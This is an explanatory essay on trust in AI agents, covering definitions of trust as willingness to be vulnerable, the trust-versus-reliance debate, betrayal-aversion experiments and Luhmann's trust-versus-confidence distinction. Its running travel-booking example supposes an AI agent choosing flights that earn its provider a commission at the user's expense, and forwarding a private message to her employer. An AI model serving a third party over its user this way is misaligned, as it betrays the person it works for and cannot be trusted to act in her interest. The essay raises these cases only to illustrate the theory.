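# Trust in AI agents as willingness to be vulnerable, and how it differs from confidence, control and deterrence

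## What does it mean to trust by being willing to be vulnerable?

Trust is a relation between a trustor, who depends on someone else for something that matters, and a trustee, who may or may not provide it. Psychologists, sociologists, economists and management scholars have disagreed for decades about whether trust is a belief, a character trait, a decision or an act. Much of the research since the mid-1990s starts from the idea that trust is a willingness to be vulnerable, meaning that the trustor accepts that the trustee could do harm, because the trustor expects that it will not. Researchers who study how people use machines now apply this idea to artificial intelligence, including AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions towards a goal, such as sending messages or making purchases, rather than only giving advice.

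Accounts of trust that otherwise have little in common share the idea of vulnerability. Bigley and Pearce (1998) reviewed the social-science literature in *Straining for Shared Meaning in Organization Science* and found that writers who used the words "trust" and "distrust" almost always had in mind an actor who could be harmed by someone else's conduct. A person who has nothing to lose from another party's behaviour has no need to trust them.

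Suppose a user gives an AI agent access to her mailbox and payment card so that it can choose and pay for flights and deal with the airline's messages. If the agent acts well, she gains $50 in saved time and money. If it doesn't, she loses $500, perhaps on a non-refundable ticket for the wrong week. Her vulnerability is the $500 that the agent's conduct could cost her. Her uncertainty is that she doesn't know, when she hands over access, what the agent will do or how the booking will turn out. Her trust is her willingness to risk the $500 because she expects the agent to book properly. Her reliance is the act of handing over the card and leaving the agent to work, which an observer could record without knowing her state of mind. The agent's trustworthiness consists of the qualities that would justify her trust. She may trust an agent that lacks those qualities or refuse to trust one that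 has them.

### The 1995 definition, clause by clause

The standard statement of this idea comes from a management paper, *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995). Mayer and his colleagues wrote it when American companies were moving to self-directed work teams, in which managers could no longer watch what each employee did. They thought earlier research had confused trust with its causes and results, and had never settled how trust relates to risk. Their one-sentence definition combines five ideas, each of which narrows what counts as trust.

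Mayer and colleagues (1995) define trust as "the willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions ...". *Willingness* is an attitude, and in their account the risk comes only from acting on it. If a user decides on Monday to give an agent her card but doesn't hand it over until Friday, she trusts the agent all week and has nothing at stake until Friday. *Vulnerability* means that she has something important to lose. Mayer and colleagues present this as their main addition to an earlier definition by the sociologist Diego Gambetta, for whom trusting someone meant thinking it probable enough that he would act to our benefit, or at least not to our harm, for us to consider cooperating with him. A user who asks the agent only for a free list of flights may think it 95% likely that the list will be good, but trust in the 1995 sense doesn't arise because she has nothing to lose.

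The willingness has to rest on an expectation that the trustee "will perform a particular action important to the trustor". This rules out resignation and recklessness. Someone who hands over her card because she no longer cares what happens to her money is willing to be vulnerable, but she does not trust. The phrase "a particular action important to the trustor" also ties trust to a task. Mayer and colleagues remark that the question "Do you trust them?" is incomplete without "to do what?". The user might trust the agent to find a fare but not to answer her employer's messages, although both tasks use the same mailbox.

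The last clause, "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party", means that the trustor's willingness must not depend on control, though she may have plenty of it. A user who could follow each step of the booking and cancel it still trusts the agent if she would let it go ahead without watching. If she would withdraw the card the moment she lost sight of the screen, she accepts only the small exposure that remains while she watches. Mayer and colleagues are not entirely consistent, because their test for observing trusting behaviour is narrower than their definition. They look for situations in which the trustor cannot monitor or control the other party, and they count monitoring as a sign that she is not taking the risk. This is sensible as a rule of evidence, since oversight and trust can produce the same conduct.

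They also require the trustee to be an identifiable party that the trustor perceives as acting towards her with volition, which raises the question of whether software can qualify. In their example, a farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the rain but does not trust the weather, because he is not making himself vulnerable to another party's actions. Weather forecasts don't change this, because the forecasters do not control the rain and their accuracy affects only how large the farmer thinks the risk is.

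### From propensity to outcome

Mayer and colleagues place trust in the middle of a causal sequence. It begins with the trustor's *propensity to trust*, a trait that stays stable across situations. The psychologist Julian Rotter had earlier measured something similar by asking people whether they agreed with general statements, for instance that parents usually keep their promises. Propensity matters most before the trustor knows anything about the particular trustee. Two users who install the same AI travel agent, with no reviews to go by, may differ widely in how readily they give it their card details.

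Once the trustor has information about the trustee, she judges his trustworthiness by his ability, benevolence and integrity. *Ability* covers the skills that matter in a specific domain, so a manager may trust a good analyst with the figures but not let him call an important customer. *Benevolence* is the extent to which the trustor believes that the trustee wants to do her good, apart from any profit motive, as a mentor may want to help a protégé without being paid to. *Integrity* is her perception that the trustee keeps to principles she finds acceptable. A businessman who pursues profit at all costs keeps to a principle, but a trustor who rejects that principle will not credit him with integrity. Mayer and colleagues note that Aristotle, in the *Rhetoric*, traced a speaker's credibility to similar qualities, namely intelligence, character and goodwill.

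A trustee can lack any one of ability, benevolence and integrity while having the other two. A mentor with a spotless record and deep knowledge of the company may have no particular attachment to a junior colleague who is deciding whether to confess a mistake to him, and he might use the confession to benefit the company at her expense. A well-meaning mentor who does not know who in the company should hear about the mistake could damage her career just as badly. "An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust" gives no weights or minimum levels for the three qualities, and it leaves open how some combinations affect trust. One example is a capable manager who treats most people badly but repeatedly favours one employee. She has good evidence of his benevolence towards her, but also good reason to wonder when he will treat her badly too. The paper suggests that whether she trusts him depends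 partly on her propensity to trust. It also predicts that integrity will matter most at the start of a relationship, when a trustor can learn about it from third parties, and that benevolence will matter more later, because the trustor can judge it only from how the trustee treats her.

Trust depends on how the trustor perceives the trustee, so an agent's real qualities affect her trust only through the evidence that reaches her. An agent with a polished interface and a poor booking record can attract more trust than it merits, at least until it books her a bad ticket.

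The trustor then compares her trust with the *perceived risk*. Mayer and colleagues use this term unusually, for the trustor's beliefs about likely gains and losses apart from any beliefs about the particular trustee. In the travel case, the stakes and the airline's refund rules belong to perceived risk, while the user's opinion of the agent belongs to trust. The trustor acts if her trust exceeds the perceived risk and does not act if it falls short. Mayer and colleagues call the act *risk taking in relationship*, and its form varies with the setting. A supervisor takes such a risk when she lets an employee handle a major account. An employee takes one when he neglects his formal duties to help with his supervisor's project and counts on her to remember it at appraisal time.

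Because the user weighs her trust against the perceived risk, the same trust can lead to different conduct. Suppose she is 95% sure that the agent will act well, and she cares only about the average result. With $50 to gain and $500 to lose, she comes out ahead by $22.50 on average (0.95 × 50 − 0.05 × 500), and she would break even at a probability of about 91%. If the trip is more expensive and the possible loss rises to $2,000, the same 95% leaves her $52.50 behind on average, and she would need to be almost 98% sure to break even. She declines the second booking even though her view of the agent hasn't changed. This arithmetic simplifies the model. Mayer and colleagues do not reduce trust to a probability, and two people who both put the chance at 95% may differ in how willing they are to face the loss. They also give no common unit for measuring trust against perceived risk, so the calculation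 illustrates how the decision works but does not predict how much risk anyone will accept.

A good outcome raises the trustor's estimate of the trustee's ability, benevolence or integrity and a bad one lowers it, which changes how much she trusts the trustee at the next encounter. Some earlier researchers held that outcomes act on trust directly, but the indirect route allows the effect to depend on how the trustor explains what happened. A user who loses $500 because the agent misread a date when booking a flight may conclude that it is bad with dates and still let it book hotels. If she finds that it picked the flight because its provider earned a commission, she has learned something about benevolence and integrity, which bears on every other task she might give it.

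Engineers have put a related idea into equations. Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, describe an early experiment by Lee and Moray, whose participants ran a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant for 60 trials over three days and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each trial. Lee and Moray modelled trust at trial *t* as

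T(t) = φ₁T(t−1) + A₁P(t) + A₁φ₂P(t−1) + A₂F(t) + A₂φ₃F(t−1) + a(t)

where P is the performance of the plant, F records whether a fault occurred, the A terms weight these two influences, the φ terms carry the past forward, and a(t) is random noise. Because trust at the previous trial appears on the right-hand side, trust has inertia: its earlier level still shapes the present one. Unlike the 1995 model, the equation runs straight from results to trust, with no step at which the operator decides why the fault occurred. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues object that it gives no reason why the influences should simply add up, and that it applies only to an experiment of this kind.

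### Why predictability is not enough

Trust requires a willingness to be vulnerable, which predictability alone does not create. Several authors before 1995 defined trust roughly as predictability. Mayer and colleagues answer with the example of a superior who always "shoots the messenger". His subordinates can predict how he will react to bad news, but they don't trust him with it, so they keep it to themselves. The more certain they are of his reaction, the less willing they become to expose themselves to it.

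Trust requires expecting an agent to behave well and being willing to bear the loss if it doesn't. Prediction is different because a person can predict harm as well as good. For example, a user might work out that a travel agent program always buys the ticket that pays its provider the highest commission. She can predict its behaviour better than that of an honest but clumsy program, but she has less reason to give it her card details.

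Mayer and colleagues argue that reliably predicting someone's good behaviour may not amount to trusting them, because the cause of the behaviour may lie outside the trustee. Strong controls can make someone act well, and a person who relies on him while they are in place may be unwilling to do so once they are gone. Predictability still matters, since a trustor who could foresee nothing would have no expectation on which to base her willingness to be vulnerable. But *Trust Us* (Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen, 2024), a Sandia National Laboratories paper on trust in AI, notes that trust stops being a relevant attitude when it is certain that the system will help and nothing can go wrong.

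### Willingness, intention, attitude or behaviour

In *Not so different after all*, Rousseau, Sitkin and colleagues (1998) looked for what the disciplines share in their understanding of trust. Their definition became a second standard, alongside that of the 1995 paper. They define trust as a psychological state that comprises "the intention to accept vulnerability based upon positive expectations" of another's intentions or behaviour. They argue that trust can arise only where there is risk and interdependence. Interdependence means that one party cannot achieve its interests without relying on the other. They treat trust as an underlying state that can cause behaviours such as cooperating and choices such as taking a risk, and can also result from them, but is not itself a behaviour or a choice.

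The two definitions are close, and researchers often treat them as one, but their wording has important differences. Mayer and colleagues require an expectation about a particular action. Rousseau and colleagues allow an expectation about the trustee's intentions, so a person can trust a colleague's goodwill without having a particular task in mind. Their definition does not mention monitoring or control, so it leaves open whether a state of mind that depends on close supervision counts as trust. They also define trust as an intention, which is a little more than the willingness in Mayer and colleagues' definition. A user may be willing to let the agent book her travel but not intend to, because she has no trips planned this year.

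*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) places trust a step further from action, defining it as the attitude that an agent, which may be a person or a machine, will help someone achieve her goals in "a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". Lee and See were engineers concerned that people relied on machines too much or too little. Pilots had left an autopilot in charge while it flew their Airbus A320 into a crash. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* had let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. But some paper mill operators had rejected automatic controllers and lost the benefit of them.

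They locate trust within a framework by the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs lead to attitudes, attitudes to intentions, and intentions to behaviour. Trust is the attitude and reliance is the behaviour. Other factors, such as a person's workload and her confidence in her own skill, affect whether her trust leads to reliance. An operator may trust an automatic controller and fully intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on. A researcher who called the intention or the behaviour "trust" would therefore attribute to trust effects that have these other causes. In a later model by Gao and Lee, which Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues also review, an operator's preference for the automatic system equals her trust in it minus her confidence in her own manual control, so of two operators who trust a machine equally, the more self-confident one will use it less.

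Because Lee and See separate trust from reliance, they can also describe when trust is misplaced. They call trust calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. Trust that exceeds the machine's capabilities is overtrust, and trust that falls short of them is what they call distrust. Calibration therefore compares trust with trustworthiness, and designers can try to bring the two closer together.

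Wisniewski and colleagues try to reconcile the 2004 definition of trust as an attitude with the 1995 definition of trust as a willingness to be vulnerable. In their example, a driver says she trusts her navigation system to find the best route in rush hour but then stays on her usual road. This seems contradictory only if "trust" names both the attitude she expresses and the intention she acts on. Wisniewski and colleagues propose calling the attitude "perceived trustworthiness" and keeping "trust" for the intention that emerges when a person weighs this attitude against perceived risk.

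The proposal changes the 1995 model more than Wisniewski and colleagues acknowledge. For Mayer and colleagues, trust is a matter of degree, and a person decides whether to act by comparing it with the risk. For Wisniewski and colleagues, trust is the result of that comparison, and it is either present or absent. The user who was 95% sure of her agent but declined the $2,000 exposure still trusts it as much as before on the 1995 account, though not enough for this booking, while on the 2024 account she does not trust it in this situation. The disagreement shows that the original definition is ambiguous, since "willingness to be vulnerable" can mean a general readiness that varies in strength or a readiness to run one specific risk.

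Other researchers define trust as the act itself. *Models of Interpersonal Trust* (Lewicki, Tomlinson and Gillespie, 2006) describes a behavioural tradition that treats trust as a rational choice, such as a cooperative move in a game, and contrasts it with the psychological tradition of Mayer and Rousseau. Choices have the advantage of being observable, but defining trust this way groups together people who made the same choice for different reasons, as the situations in the travel case show.

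| Situation | Attitude (Lee and See) | Willingness (Mayer and colleagues) | Intention (Rousseau and colleagues) | Behaviour (trust as a choice) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She thinks the agent would book well but will not expose $500 to it | Yes | No | No | No |
| She would hand over her card but has no trip to book | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| She means to hand it over tonight, but the service is down | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
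| Her employer makes her use the agent, and she expects a bad booking | No | No | No | Yes |

The last row is the most damaging to a purely behavioural definition, under which a user can trust an agent she expects to let her down. The first row shows what a definition based only on attitude leaves out, since she can think well of an agent and still refuse to risk anything on it. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues report that trust and reliance generally rise together, but that the strength of the link varies widely.

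Bigley and Pearce doubted that research would settle on a single definition of trust. Some researchers they reviewed equate trust with the state of being vulnerable, others with a calculation of how likely harm is, and one, the sociologist Lynne Zucker, with expectations so taken for granted that people notice their vulnerability only after someone has hurt them. Bigley and Pearce feared that a definition broad enough for all of these would be too complicated to use or too vague to test, and they suggested asking "Which trust and when?" instead of "What is trust?". For deciding whether to give an AI agent a mailbox and a payment card, willingness to be vulnerable is arguably the right definition, because it describes the step from having an opinion about the agent to being ready to lose money by it. But Mayer and colleagues acknowledged that trust itself is the hardest part of their model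 to measure, because a researcher has to detect the willingness before the person acts on it.

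## Can an AI agent be trusted, or only relied on?

Mayer and colleagues limit their definition of trust to a trustee "who is perceived to act and react with volition toward the trustor". Acting with volition means acting from one's own will, with the ability to do otherwise. This is why their farmer cannot trust the weather, and it seems to rule out most machines too. But the word "perceived" makes the condition depend on what the trustor believes. A travel agent program meets it for a user who thinks of the program as an assistant that considers her interests and picks a flight, but not for a neighbour who thinks of it as a long booking form. On the 1995 wording, the neighbour can only rely on the program.

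Such beliefs can be wrong in either direction. A user may think she is dealing with a program when a clerk in a call centre is typing the replies. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026) describes an experiment in which the researchers told participants that artificial agents held or controlled some positions in the group, although every player was human. If participants treat the supposed AI players differently, the reason must be what they believe about them. Whether people trust AI agents is therefore partly a question for psychologists, while philosophers have mostly argued about whether such trust makes sense.

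### The case for reliance only

The philosophers' case starts from a distinction between reliance, which can end only in disappointment, and trust, which can end in betrayal. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) traces this distinction to Annette Baier's 1986 paper *Trust and Antitrust*. A person who sits on a stool relies on it to hold her weight. If it collapses, she may be hurt and annoyed, but she won't feel betrayed, because she never thought the stool had intentions. A friend who promised to hold her ladder and then wandered off has betrayed her, even if she fell no further. Because the test depends on how someone would react to a failure, it can distinguish two people who behave identically beforehand. Two users may give an agent the same payment card at the same odds of failure, and after a bad booking one will want a refund while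 the other will feel wronged.

Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, take three requirements for trust from Carolyn McLeod's survey of the philosophical literature. The trustor must be open to betrayal, and must be able to rely on the trustee to be competent and to be willing to do what she trusts it to do. An AI agent can be competent. It is harder to say whether it can be willing, and philosophers disagree about what willingness consists of even between people. Some think the trustee must feel goodwill towards the trustor, while others think self-interest is enough. Katherine Hawley, whose work Jacovi and colleagues draw on, ties trust to the trustee's commitments.

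The argument against trust in AI is that a party can betray someone only if it has motives towards her or recognises a commitment to her. Today's AI systems have no motives and recognise no commitments, so people can only rely on them. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, call this the standard philosophical claim and quote a blunt version, "people trust people, not technology". The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who sat on the European Commission's expert group on AI, called the idea of trustworthy AI conceptual nonsense. His complaint was partly political, because he thought companies had too much influence over the group's guidelines and would use the language of trust to look ethical. Baltes and colleagues report that other critics object that AI systems have no emotions or that nobody can hold them responsible.

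*Foundational concepts in person-machine teaming* (2023), a review by researchers in robotics and intelligent systems, adds that machines have nothing to lose, because they are indifferent to their own survival and have no social or emotional values to protect. It says that an imbalance of vulnerability between partners is usually enough to undermine trust. This is a good reason to doubt that a person and a machine can trust *each other*, but a weaker reason to doubt that a person can trust a machine, because the 1995 definition requires only the trustor to be vulnerable. A patient under anaesthetic may trust her surgeon even though she risks far more than he does. The review itself says that a person can be harmed whether she relies on a person or a machine.

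Whether an AI agent can be trusted depends largely on what it means for a trustee to be willing. If the trustee has to feel goodwill, a system without consciousness cannot be willing, and the critics are right about any such system. If responding reliably to commitments is enough, the answer is less clear. Suppose a user tells her AI agent to read only messages from airlines, and it leaves the rest of her mailbox alone for a year, even when reading her calendar invitations would have made its job easier. A critic can say that the agent followed an instruction rather than honoured a commitment, but must then explain the difference without assuming that only persons have commitments. Baltes and colleagues note that several philosophers defend trust in AI by adapting existing theories of trust to it.

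### How defenders of trust in AI reply

People treat AI systems as if they could trust them. Everett and colleagues review evidence that people apply social rules to machines and perceive personalities in them. In one preprint they cite, participants thought it made sense to speak of trusting an AI system, but not of trusting the moon or a number. For many users, then, the 1995 condition of perceived volition is probably met. This doesn't answer the critics, since many people can make the same mistake. Everett and colleagues accept that trust in AI may, strictly speaking, be a conceptual mistake, but they keep the term because they cannot explain people's behaviour towards AI without it.

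A functional account goes further and identifies trust by its role in how the trustor thinks and acts. A state of mind that leads a user to expect help, accept a possible loss and stop checking counts as trust, whatever is going on inside the trustee. Lee and See's definition is functional in this sense because its "agent" may be a person or a machine. A functional account can also include more than the expectation of good performance. Everett and colleagues describe *moral trust*, in which people judge whether a system is ethical and sincere as well as whether it works. This requires only that people treat the system as a moral agent. For example, people strongly distrust autonomous weapons largely because they see them as less moral than human soldiers, even though such weapons could be more efficient.

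A functional account of trust can lose sight of vulnerability when engineers put it into practice. *Foundational concepts in person-machine teaming* observes that when engineers apply the concept of trust to machines, they often replace vulnerability with risk or uncertainty, which they can express as probabilities. But a 2% chance of error doesn't describe what a user may suffer when her agent forwards a private message to her employer, such as embarrassment at work and anxiety about what else the agent has sent.

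Another reply is that the user trusts the people behind the system. Jacovi and colleagues hold that an AI model has no intent, but that its developer's intent shows in what the model can do. They call it interpersonal trust by proxy when a user trusts a system because she trusts its developer. They suggest, for instance, that people who face discrimination have more reason to trust AI tools from teams that represent them. Even a strict follower of Baier can accept trust by proxy, because the trustee is a person. In the travel case, the provider has betrayed the user if it programmed the agent to prefer flights that pay a commission, but has only sold her a faulty product if the agent misread a date.

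Saffarizadeh, Keil and Maruping (2024), in *Relationship Between Trust in the Artificial Intelligence Creator and Trust in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, ran four randomised experiments on how trust in a creator passes to its system. They treat the system's alignment and steerability as crucial, including whether its creator or its user can direct it. This plausibly matters because a user can learn little from the creator's good character about a system that the creator doesn't direct. Trust by proxy also works best when somebody chose the system's conduct. If an agent takes dozens of steps on its own and causes a loss that neither its developer nor its user intended, someone may have been negligent, but it is hard to say who betrayed the user.

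### Trust as the expectation that a contract will hold

Jacovi and colleagues also defend trust in the AI system itself. In their account, a person who trusts an AI model believes that it will keep to a contract, a stated or implied description of what it will do in a given context. A model is trustworthy to a contract if it is capable of maintaining it. A person trusts the model to that contract if they perceive it as trustworthy in this sense and accept vulnerability to its actions. If the person perceives no risk, there is no trust. Accuracy, privacy, fairness and so on can each have a separate contract, so Jacovi and colleagues insist that anyone who discusses trust in an AI system should say which contract they mean.

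They introduce the idea with a model that is right only half the time on a task with two possible answers, no better than chance. Without more information, it seems obvious that nobody should trust it to be correct. An explanation might reveal that the model is usually right about some kinds of case and usually wrong about others. The user could then anticipate when it will be right, even though its accuracy hasn't changed. For example, a travel agent program might handle 95% of simple return trips correctly but only 5% of trips with several stops. A user who books equal numbers of each will find it right half the time. Once she knows the pattern, she can give it the return trips and book the others herself.

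Jacovi and colleagues also use the contract to define *warranted* trust, which is trust caused by the model's trustworthiness. If a user trusts an agent because its interface looks expensive, her trust is unwarranted even if the agent is excellent, because she would still trust the agent if its work got much worse. To test whether trust is warranted, they propose measuring how much people trust a model, making the model better or worse, and then measuring their trust again. The size of the change in trust would show how far it was warranted.

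Jacovi and colleagues reject the word "reliance" for AI because people attribute intent to AI systems, but they agree with Baier's followers that these systems have no real intent. The two sides disagree about whether mistakenly attributing intent is enough for trust. Jacovi and colleagues also choose the word "contract" partly because it implies an obligation on the developer, so their account still involves the people behind the system.

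Jacovi and colleagues' definition of trustworthiness suits a classifier better than an AI agent. A classifier that can sort medical images correctly will normally do so. An agent might be able to find the cheapest fare and still pick the one that pays its provider a commission. They could answer that the provider's intent has made the agent incapable of keeping its contract to find the cheapest fare, but this stretches the ordinary meaning of "incapable". The user worries that the agent could have served her and didn't, which is close to the worry people have about one another's benevolence.

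### How much people will pay to avoid betrayal

People who think they might be betrayed behave differently from people who only face a loss, and economists have tried to measure the difference. In *Trust, risk and betrayal*, Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004) asked whether trusting a stranger is the same as taking a bet. They tested this with 145 students in a laboratory at Harvard Business School. Each first player chose between a sure $10 and an uncertain payoff of either $15 or $8. In the Trust game, a second player decided the outcome. She could choose $15 for each of them, or take $22 for herself and leave him with $8, less than he would have had if he hadn't trusted her. In the Decision problem, there was no second player, and a draw from a bowl of marbles decided the outcome. The Risky Dictator game also used marbles, but a second person received $15 or $22, as in the Trust game, and had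 no say in the outcome.

Bohnet and Zeckhauser asked each first player for his *minimum acceptable probability* (MAP), the lowest chance of getting $15 at which he would take the risk. They had already fixed the true probability, or in the Trust game let the second players' choices fix it, but did not reveal it beforehand. If it was at least as high as the player's MAP, he took the risk, and otherwise he received $10. He could gain nothing by misstating his MAP, because his answer had no effect on the true probability. If U stands for how much he values each outcome, he is indifferent between the risk and the sure payment when

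MAP = (U(10) − U(8)) / (U(15) − U(8))

For someone who cares only about his average earnings, this gives 2/7, or about 0.29. The true probability was also about 0.29, because 9 of the 31 second players in the Trust game chose to reward trust. The experimenters matched that probability in the other two treatments by using 29 white marbles out of 100.

| Treatment | What settles the result | First players | Mean MAP | Median MAP |
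|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision problem | Marbles | 25 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Risky Dictator game | Marbles, with a second person affected | 29 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Trust game | The second player | 31 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

First players demanded much better odds when a person, rather than the marbles, decided the outcome, and the difference between the Trust game and the Risky Dictator game was statistically significant (p < 0.01). Concern about the second person's earnings can't explain the difference, since those earnings were the same in both games. The Risky Dictator game did not differ significantly from the Decision problem. Bohnet and Zeckhauser conclude that people dislike being betrayed, apart from losing the money, and that this lowers the value of the bad outcome. As a rough estimate from the formula, a player who cares only about averages and sets his MAP at 0.54 is treating the $8 left to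 him after a betrayal as if it were worth about $4.

Bohnet and Zeckhauser admit that their data cannot rule out every other explanation. The players may have disliked handing control to another person, or the effort of judging whether a stranger is trustworthy. They favor betrayal as the explanation because employers in other experiments paid to punish workers who had let them down, which a dislike of losing control wouldn't explain. *What you don’t know won’t hurt you*, which reports an experiment designed to isolate betrayal aversion, cautions that loss aversion and other factors unrelated to betrayal could have contributed to the gap in earlier studies. But the pattern isn't limited to Boston students. In a study covering Brazil, China, Oman, Switzerland, Turkey and the United States, Bohnet, Greig and colleagues (2008, *Betrayal Aversion*) found that MAPs were generally higher when the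 outcome depended on a person than when it depended on chance.

### Perceived agency

An AI agent lies somewhere between the bowl of marbles and the stranger. In *Artificial Intelligence, Trust, and Perceptions of Agency*, the management scholars Vanneste and Puranam argue that people usually see modern AI as having more agency (the capacity to think, plan and act) than other technologies but less than humans. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Could More Human-Like AI Undermine Trust?*, they explain that systems that learn from data seem more agentic than older programs with fixed rules, because learning systems are less predictable and users often can't tell how they reach their conclusions.

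They propose that perceived agency affects trust in three ways. First, an AI system that seems more agentic also seems more capable, which raises trust in it. Second, people pay more attention to whether the system itself is trustworthy and less to whether its designer is. For example, a user who sees her travel agent program as a booking form asks whether the company that made it is honest, but if she sees it as an assistant, she starts to ask whether the program is looking after her. Its apparent benevolence then matters more. Third, a failure feels more like betrayal when the system seems more agentic, but this effect lowers trust, because people who anticipate that feeling are more reluctant to trust the system.

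Making an agent more human-like can raise or lower trust overall, as the travel case shows. With $50 to gain and $500 to lose, the user needs the agent to book properly about 91% of the time to break even. Suppose she sees it as a plain tool and puts the chance at 92%, so she hands over her card. The provider then gives the agent a name and a warm voice. She now thinks it is more capable and puts the chance at 93%, but she would also feel betrayed if it failed, and avoiding that feeling is worth $200 to her. Her break-even point rises to 700/750, or just over 93%, so she keeps her card. If the name and voice had raised her estimate to 95%, she would still have handed it over. Vanneste and Puranam therefore warn designers that people may trust a human-like agent less than a plain one, and add that designers could use this effect deliberately where people rely on AI too much.

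This flexibility makes the theory hard to refute with a single comparison, because a rise in trust and a fall in trust both fit it. A good test would measure perceived capability and expected betrayal separately. The answer matters in practice. Kormylo, Adjerid and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Till Tech Do Us Part* that betrayal aversion may be one reason people turn down expert advice, sometimes with dangerous results. If people fear betrayal less from an algorithm, they might accept advice from it that they would refuse from a human expert.

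### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

Recent experiments have produced conflicting results on whether people trust machines more or less than other people. In a trust game reported in *Rage Against the Machine or Humans?* (2025), participants trusted humans less than a machine, even after the researchers controlled for participants' attitudes and beliefs. Facial-expression software also detected more anger at human trustees while participants were deciding. The researchers attribute part of the pattern to betrayal aversion. These results favour the view that machines are only relied on, at least as a description of how people feel, since participants seem to have dreaded betrayal by a person more than a bad result from a machine.

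PsyPost's *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (2026) reports the opposite result. Across five games, participants trusted and cooperated less when they knew ChatGPT was making the other side's decisions. They offered it less money when dividing a sum. In the Stag Hunt, where two players do best by hunting a stag together but either can settle for a hare alone, they were more likely to choose the hare. They expected the system to be selfish and less fair than a person. It is hard to describe this as reliance on a tool, because people don't expect tools to be selfish. The participants' caution suggests that they saw ChatGPT as something with motives, as the 1995 condition requires, and distrusted it for that reason.

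The two results may be compatible. A player with a low opinion of how ChatGPT will behave thinks it less likely to treat him well, whereas betrayal aversion makes him require better odds of good treatment before he will trust. *Rage Against the Machine or Humans?* tries to isolate betrayal aversion by holding beliefs constant, while the players in the PsyPost report acted on their beliefs. A person could expect worse treatment from an AI system than from a stranger and still mind it less when it came. The two experiments used different games and different machines, so this explanation needs a direct test.

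*When Trust Collides* (2025) compares two kinds of AI opponent in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. After playing, 83.3% of participants said they would condemn a betrayal by an agent based on a large language model more than one by an agent that followed fixed rules. One reason was that the language model's betrayals seemed more deliberate. Yet 60% thought the rule-based agent produced more reliable results. The difference in condemnation supports Vanneste and Puranam's claim that perceived agency makes a failure feel more like betrayal. It is also evidence against the view that people feel only disappointment when software fails them. But participants compared two machines, so their answers don't show that anyone would condemn a language model as harshly as a human cheat.

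*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) tests the effect of design more directly, in several countries. Participants received 100 points, worth real money, and chose how many to send to an AI system. The researchers tripled whatever they sent, and the system then decided how much to return. Human-like design made people see the system as more human, but its effects on trust differed between countries. This fits the prediction that greater perceived agency can raise or lower trust, although cultural differences unrelated to betrayal could produce the same result. The researchers also told participants that the system was motivated to maximise its own points. This is the kind of motive that the philosophers say AI systems lack, and participants might have thought about betrayal less if nobody had mentioned it.

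Baier's followers can accept all of these results, because a person can feel betrayed by something that is incapable of betraying her. They would say she has misunderstood the agent, and they may be right. But if she expects to feel betrayed when things go wrong, she will want better odds of a good outcome before she gives the agent her payment card, whether or not the feeling would be justified.

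## How does trust differ from confidence?

Some users worry that an AI agent might betray them, while others hand over their card details without considering what could go wrong. The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann distinguished these states of mind in *Familiarity, Confidence, Trust* (2000), an essay first published in 1988. He says that trust and confidence both involve expecting something that may not happen, but only a trusting person sees herself as taking a chance.

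Confidence is the normal case. People expect that politicians will try to avoid war and that no car will swerve off the road and hit them on a Sunday walk. They ignore the possibility of disappointment partly because it is remote and partly because they don't know what else to do. Anyone who took every such possibility seriously would live in permanent uncertainty. Luhmann distinguishes confidence from trust by whether a person considers alternatives. Someone who leaves home every morning without a weapon, and never thinks of taking one, is in a situation of confidence.

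A person trusts when she chooses one course over others even though she knows that someone else's conduct may disappoint her. Luhmann's examples are buying a used car and leaving a babysitter alone in the flat. The buyer and the parent could avoid the risk, but only by doing without the car or the evening out. Similarly, a user trusts an AI travel agent if she considers booking the flight herself, realises that the agent might pick the wrong week, and gives it her card anyway. If it has never occurred to her that the ticket could be wrong, she has confidence rather than trust.

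Luhmann separates trust and confidence from familiarity, which is knowing one's way around. A user may know every button on the agent's screen and still refuse to let the agent pay for anything. But people can form trust only within a familiar world, so a change in that world can affect their trust. If the provider redesigned the agent overnight, the user might hesitate over a booking she would have approved the day before.

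### Risk, danger and blame

Luhmann ties trust to risk and confidence to danger. A risk is a possible loss that depends on a person's own decision, while a danger threatens her whatever she decides. The distinction does not depend on how likely the loss is. Suppose an airline's computer loses one in every 1,000 bookings, whoever makes them, and an AI agent botches bookings at the same rate. A traveller who has to fly with that airline faces a danger from its computer, but she takes a risk by using the agent if she could have booked by hand.

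He thinks people learned to see the world this way fairly recently. The word "risk" spread through European languages only after printing was invented. The Last Judgement comes as a surprise in the Bible, but by the late Middle Ages Christians, influenced by the confessional, had begun to treat it as the foreseeable result of the sins they chose to commit.

Trust and confidence also lead to different reactions when things go wrong. A confident person blames something outside herself, whereas a trusting person has to consider her own part and may regret her choice. This regret differs from betrayal, a feeling about the trustee that Baier's followers use to separate trust from reliance. A user whose agent bought a bad ticket to earn a commission could feel both regret and betrayal.

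Luhmann adds that trust is possible only where the potential damage may exceed the advantage. Otherwise, he argues, a person calculates that the risk is acceptable and goes ahead. The travel case meets this condition, since the user could lose $500 and gain only $50. But Luhmann's reason for the condition is weak, because a user can calculate just as well when the possible loss is larger than the gain. If she is 95% sure of the agent, her expected gain is still larger than her expected loss. Mayer and colleagues require only that she has something important to lose.

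### How trust turns into confidence

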